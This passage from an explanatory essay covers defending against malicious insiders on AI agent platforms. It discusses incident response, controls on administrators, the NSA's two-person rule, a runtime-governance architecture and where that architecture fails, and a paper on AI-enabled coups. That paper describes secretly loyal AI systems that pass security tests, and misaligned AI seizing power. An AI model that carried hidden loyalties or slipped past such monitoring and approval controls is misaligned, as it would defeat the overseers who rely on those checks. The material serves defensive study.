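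Scalzi's example of a suspicious action is an attempt to hijack an agent with hidden instructions. But a payment may look ordinary when the agent's builder told it to make that payment. Microsoft has also introduced "Guardian Agents", which monitor other agents and restrict their access when they behave riskily (Pogorelec, 2026, *Microsoft wants to limit AI agents’ permissions when they stray*). There appears to be no public test of how well Guardian Agents recognise deliberate misuse by a builder.

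Simple limits may work better here. A finance system that holds every payment to a new supplier for one working day gives people time to read the alert, and it doesn't have to recognise the insider.

### What to do when an alert looks real

Most alerts will be false, so the initial response should be easy to undo. Pausing an agent for an hour delays some work, whereas suspending an innocent employee does lasting damage. If the alert survives a quick check, the company should take these steps in order:

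1. **Suspend the agent.** Administrators can quarantine a Copilot Studio agent. Glean advises pausing a scheduled agent by unsharing it or removing its subscriptions. In ChatGPT, administrators can unpublish or delete an agent, but unpublishing doesn't help with a private one. If they have to delete it, they should save its full configuration first. Any schedules and triggers must stop too, and the suspect should lose the right to edit or restart the agent.
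2. **Revoke its connections and tokens.** This includes the agent's sign-ins to other systems, any keys written into it, and tokens that let other programs start it. Someone may have copied a key, and it would still work after the agent has stopped. If other agents share a connection, they will stop working as well, so their owners need a warning.
3. **Preserve the logs.** Someone independent of the suspect should export the platform's logs, the connected systems' logs, the transcripts and the agent's earlier versions. They should also switch off any setting that would soon delete this material.
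4. **Check copies and dependent agents.** ChatGPT builders can duplicate an agent, and a copy may carry the same harmful instruction. The company should also examine agents that call the suspended one, agents it can call, and anything else the same person has built or edited.
5. **Notify the people whose access the agent used.** The finance analyst can go through the list of payments and pick out those nobody should have made. If the analyst is a suspect, the finance system's owner should do this instead. The company may also have a legal duty to tell customers whose data the agent exposed, sometimes within days.

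The company should decide beforehand who may suspend an agent outside working hours and what happens to the work it was doing. It can rehearse with a harmless scheduled agent that has one connection and one copy. If the copy runs again the next night, the team missed something in the fourth step.

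## When the insider is an administrator

A company relies on an administrator to suspend a harmful agent, save the logs and remove the suspect's rights. If the suspect is an administrator, the company may be asking that person to investigate themselves. An administrator may also run the review that a builder's agent has to pass, and be able to change its rules.

### What one administrator can do

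The following table lists powers that one person can hold in ChatGPT and in Microsoft 365, according to guides from OpenAI and Microsoft.

| Power | ChatGPT workspace agents | Microsoft 365 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Grant rights | Decide who may build agents, publish them, and publish them with shared connections | Decide whether new agents and updates need approval |
| Widen an agent's access | Turn on apps and their write actions for the workspace | Consent to the permissions an agent requests, including those it can use with no person present |
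| Approve agents | No built-in reviewer; the right to publish is enough | Approve new agents, copies of them and updates |
| Spread agents | Allow agents in Slack | Install an agent for chosen users, so that it is ready when they open Copilot |
| Remove agents | Unpublish or delete them | Block them, and delete some kinds |

Neither guide requires different people to hold these powers. Microsoft requires a separate administrative action at each stage, but one administrator could take them all. It also advises customers to configure the approval controls in a single session. That makes sense because the controls depend on one another, but an administrator who can set them all up in one session can presumably disable them just as quickly.

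Microsoft explains that the approvals limit the damage if an attacker takes over a developer's account. An attacker with an administrator's account would be the one giving the approvals.

Running the agent platform doesn't give an administrator control of permissions in the finance system, so a company gains a good deal by having different people run the two. Many small companies can't do this, because one person looks after all their software.

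### Six controls and their costs

The simplest control is to forbid administrators from approving their own agents. This stops one person from building the invoice agent, giving it a payment tool and declaring it safe. The ban should also cover agents that the administrator has edited or that use their account. Otherwise the administrator could ask a junior colleague to submit the agent, then approve it personally. The company needs at least two qualified approvers, and some requests will wait when one is away.

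An administrator who can't approve an agent may still be able to turn approval off. Requiring a second administrator to approve rule changes prevents one from doing this alone. The requirement should apply when someone exempts a user from review, enables a high-impact action or gives out administrator rights. This adds little work because rules change less often than agents do. If a company makes 20 such changes a month and the second administrator spends ten minutes on each, that takes 40 hours a year. Urgent changes will take longer, and the second administrator has to understand the changes they approve.

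Companies can also grant administrator rights for a limited time, such as two hours for a stated task. An outsider who steals the account at any other time gets only an ordinary user's rights. A malicious administrator can still request the rights for a plausible reason, and an agent approved during those two hours may run for months. Someone else should therefore review the administrator's changes after the rights expire. Administrators will find the extra requests tedious, especially while fixing an outage.

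When the platform and audit roles are separate, the person who runs the agents doesn't decide what to log or who receives the alerts. This stops an administrator from turning off logging or alerts before abusing the platform. But the company has to train and pay another person, who will see sensitive material in the logs and also needs supervision.

Copying the logs to a system the administrator can't reach protects evidence that already exists. It doesn't stop a false payment, but it makes one much harder to hide. The copy costs money to store and creates a second place from which someone could leak prompts and personal data. An administrator might be able to stop the copying, so the company needs an alert if new records stop arriving.

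Strict controls can lock everyone out when the approvers are ill or the sign-in system fails. Companies therefore keep emergency "break-glass" accounts that bypass the normal rules. An insider could use one to avoid every other control. Any use of the account should therefore alert several people at once, and someone who can't use it should review every action afterwards. The review takes perhaps a few hours each time. The company accepts that the insider may do some damage before anyone reads the alert.

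Most of this is left to the customer:

| Control | ChatGPT workspace agents | Microsoft 365 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No approval of one's own agents | Company policy | Company policy; the publishing guide asks for separate actions, not separate people |
| Two people for rule changes | Company policy | The publishing guide doesn't require it |
| Time-limited administrator rights | Company policy | Available through Privileged Identity Management, a feature of Entra, if the company sets it up |
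| Separate audit role | Company policy | Available in Purview, Microsoft's compliance product, if the company assigns the roles to different people |
| Logs beyond the administrator's reach | Partly enforced: nobody can alter the log files, but the company has to copy them | The company has to copy them |
| Review of emergency access | Company policy | Microsoft recommends emergency accounts and monitoring; the company has to do the review |

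In the ChatGPT column, "company policy" means that OpenAI's security overview describes no built-in control. However, OpenAI lets customers assign roles to groups of users, so a company could add someone to a publishing group for one day and then remove them. The company should test whether this also works for administrators.

Since OpenAI leaves the review rules to administrators, someone senior who doesn't administer the platform should approve them.

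A company with a single administrator can't use most of these controls. It can still send a copy of the logs to an outside auditor and have a director hold the emergency account. For larger companies, two-person approval of rule changes probably deserves priority, because an administrator who can change the rules alone can undo the other controls.

### The NSA's two-person rule

The best-documented attempt to restrain administrators this way began at the US National Security Agency (NSA) in 2013. Edward Snowden, who worked for an NSA contractor in Hawaii and had been a system administrator, gave journalists secret documents about the agency's surveillance. The Department of Defense Inspector General later estimated that he had copied about 1.5 million documents between August 2012 and May 2013.

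That June, the NSA's director, Keith Alexander, told the House Select Intelligence Committee that system administrators help run a network and set up its auditing. He called misuse of those powers "a huge problem" and said the agency was working on a two-person rule. According to Dark Reading's *NSA Tests IT Access Control Restrictions*, one option was to require two people of comparable authority and experience whenever anyone opened highly sensitive data, even for maintenance. An experienced partner is more likely than a guard to notice something wrong, but each job then requires two skilled people.

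By July, Alexander said the agency had developed the rule, as Democracy Now!'s *NSA Chief* (2013) reported. It would take time to spread because some 15,000 sites needed fixing, according to a summary on LinuxSecurity.

The rule became one of 40 measures in a campaign called Secure-the-Net. In June 2015, the NSA told Congress it had completed 34 of them. The Inspector General then examined seven measures at four sites and finished the audit in August 2016. FCW's *Watchdog* (2017) reported the results after the government declassified part of the audit.

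| Measure | What the auditors found |
| --- | --- |
| A new model with levels of administrator rights | Effectively implemented |
| Counting administrators and removing rights they didn't need | Effectively implemented |
| Two-person access to data centres and machine rooms | Partly implemented |
| Two-stage sign-in for administrators | Partly implemented |
| Technology to monitor privileged users | Not effectively implemented |
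| Fewer privileged users | Not achieved; the number kept rising |
| Fewer people authorised to move data on removable media | Not achieved; the number kept rising |

The Department of Defense Inspector General found unlocked server racks and other unsecured equipment inside the protected rooms at three of the four sites. The NSA also lacked guidance on managing the keys. Two people might have to open the door together, but one of them could then reach a server without another key.

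The NSA's attempt to reduce its number of privileged users failed partly because it hadn't known how many it had. Officials had kept the count by hand in a spreadsheet they no longer had. They revoked privileged access for a group of users and made them apply to get it back. The auditors thought the resulting count should have been the starting point for reductions, but the NSA reported it as the reduction. A company that wants fewer agent administrators should first count the ones it has.

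The NSA replied that it had acted quickly because the danger was urgent, and that no single measure could remove every threat. It considered its progress "a good news story". The auditors agreed that the agency had reduced some of the risk, but found that it had reported partly finished measures as complete.

The problem with the rooms lasted much longer. Almost nine years after Alexander announced the rule, NSA OIG's *Semiannual Report to Congress* (2022), from the agency's own inspector general, still listed two-person access to data centres and equipment rooms among its significant open findings. NSA OIG's *Semiannual Report to Congress* (2023) identifies open recommendations only by number, so it doesn't show whether the NSA had fixed the problem by then.

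These reports are better evidence of how hard the rule was to apply than of whether it works. The audits concentrated on access to rooms, but an administrator can do a lot of harm without entering them. The public versions also don't show whether the rule ever stopped a leak.

Two-person control should be easier to enforce on an agent platform than at the NSA, which had to change locks and habits in thousands of places. The vendor could program the platform to reject any rule change without a second approval for every customer that turns on the requirement. But a platform can also leave a way around the control. OpenAI, for example, lets administrators delete agents through either a website or a programming interface. If only the website required a second approval, an administrator could delete an agent through the programming interface without one.

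### What the five-plane architecture can't prevent

Some researchers want separate software to check every action an agent takes, including those taken for an administrator. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (Tallam, 2026) divides this work among five "planes". The reasoning plane decides whether an action may go ahead. The other four enforce the decision in the company's network, sign-in systems and data stores, and on the machines where agents run.

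Tallam's list of adversaries includes insiders with elevated authority, who may misuse it themselves or have an agent misuse it for them. As in Muruaga's system, Tallam's software blocks forbidden combinations of actions within a session, and authority can only shrink along a chain of delegation. The limit on delegation does little when an administrator starts the chain, because the administrator's rights are already broad.

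Tallam's approval rules could restrain an administrator more, because they require approval for a capability instead of a named action. If a rule requires approval for emails to outsiders, an agent might avoid it by putting the same data in a calendar invitation. A rule that covers any action that sends data outside the company would require approval for both.

All of this depends on the reasoning plane, which makes every decision. Tallam writes that compromising it would be "catastrophic" and leaves that case out of the main threat model. Tallam proposes detecting a compromise through audits. The reasoning plane always produces the same decision from the same inputs, so an auditor can rerun past decisions and look for any that don't match the recorded policy.

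That check would catch someone who secretly tampered with the software. It would probably miss an administrator who used legitimate access to weaken the policy, because later decisions would match the new policy. The company would still need a second person to approve policy changes.

The auditor also needs logs that the administrator hasn't altered. In Tallam's design, each record includes a fingerprint of the one before it. If someone deletes a record from the middle, the fingerprint in the next record no longer matches. Deleting the last record leaves no mismatch, because nothing comes after it. To address this, Tallam adds a periodic signed statement of which record is the latest.

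Tallam tested this by deleting one randomly chosen record from a log, 2,000 times. The fingerprints alone revealed 88.2% of the deletions. With the signed statements, the system detected all of them. In the missed 11.8%, the deleted record was the last one in the log, which suggests that the test logs contained only eight or nine records on average. In a log with a million records, a random deletion would almost never hit the last one. But an administrator wouldn't delete at random. The most recent records describe what the administrator has just done, so the signed statements matter more than the 88.2% figure implies.

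Tallam acknowledges several remaining weaknesses. Someone who steals a signing key can forge its owner's permission, and someone who can suppress the signed statements can hide deletions again. Detecting a compromised reasoning plane requires log protection that sits outside that plane. Hurried approvers are another weakness, and the system can't recall an email once an agent has sent it.

The tests covered only the core software, with simulated agents and enforcement layers, so they don't show how the architecture would perform in a company. Tallam lists a full test on live agents as future work.

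### When leaders no longer need staff to cooperate

Two-person control works because the other person can refuse. *AI-enabled coups* (Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, 2025) applies a similar idea to governments and armies. A president or general who wants to seize power illegally needs soldiers to follow orders, officials to carry out policies, and technical staff to keep systems running. Any of them may refuse, resign or warn the public.

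Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar argue that sufficiently capable AI could remove this restraint. If AI systems could do the work of soldiers and officials, leaders could replace those people with systems loyal to them personally. A very small group, or even one person, might then be able to stage a coup, including in an established democracy.

The paper describes two other routes. The head of an AI project could build secretly loyal systems, which would pass security tests and later act for that person. Or a few officials could keep the most capable AI to themselves and use it for weapons development, planning, persuasion and hacking. The three routes could reinforce one another, since secretly loyal systems would be most useful to someone who had already replaced many staff.

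There are several reasons to doubt the argument:

- Replacing an army or a civil service would take years, and courts, legislatures and rivals could object along the way. On the other hand, each replacement might have an ordinary justification, such as saving money, so opponents might not object until late.
- AI systems might refuse to help. Developers can train them to do so, but the people planning the coup might control the training.
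- Staff have often cooperated with illegal seizures of power, out of fear, loyalty or self-interest. Their cooperation is an unreliable check, although losing it would still matter in the cases where they would have refused.

Anyone who relied on AI to seize a country would also be taking a large risk. In an online discussion of *AI-enabled coups*, one commenter argued that a human coup attempt would make it much easier for misaligned AI (AI that pursues goals its users don't share) to take power itself. The plotters would have to trust the AI and couldn't easily use other people to control it. This risk might deter a cautious leader, but if a reckless one went ahead anyway, it would make the attempt more dangerous for everyone else.

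Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar recommend that AI developers write and enforce rules against this kind of misuse, audit their systems for secret loyalties, and share their most capable systems with several independent parties. They want governments to set principles for their own use of advanced AI, supervise developers more closely, and buy AI for critical systems from more than one supplier.

Several of these safeguards resemble controls on an administrator. An audit for secret loyalties needs auditors whom the project's head can't dismiss, just as an agent platform's logs need protection from its administrator. Using several suppliers prevents one disloyal developer from controlling every system. But sharing powerful AI more widely gives more people the chance to misuse it, and several suppliers are harder to supervise than one.

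Office agent platforms provide only a little evidence about this. They show that one person can set up software to do work that used to pass through a colleague, and that the colleague's chance to object can disappear without anyone deciding to remove it. They also show that vendors leave many controls on administrators to the customer. But an agent that pays invoices is much less capable than an AI system that could replace a ministry. A dishonest administrator also has to worry about banks, auditors and the police, whereas the leaders of a successful coup might control all of them.

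The NSA's experience is more relevant to the proposed safeguards. The agency had money, skilled staff, a public scandal and pressure from Congress, but its inspectors were still finding faults in its two-person controls almost nine years later. A government that waited until AI had replaced most of its staff before adding similar controls might not have that much time to fix them.
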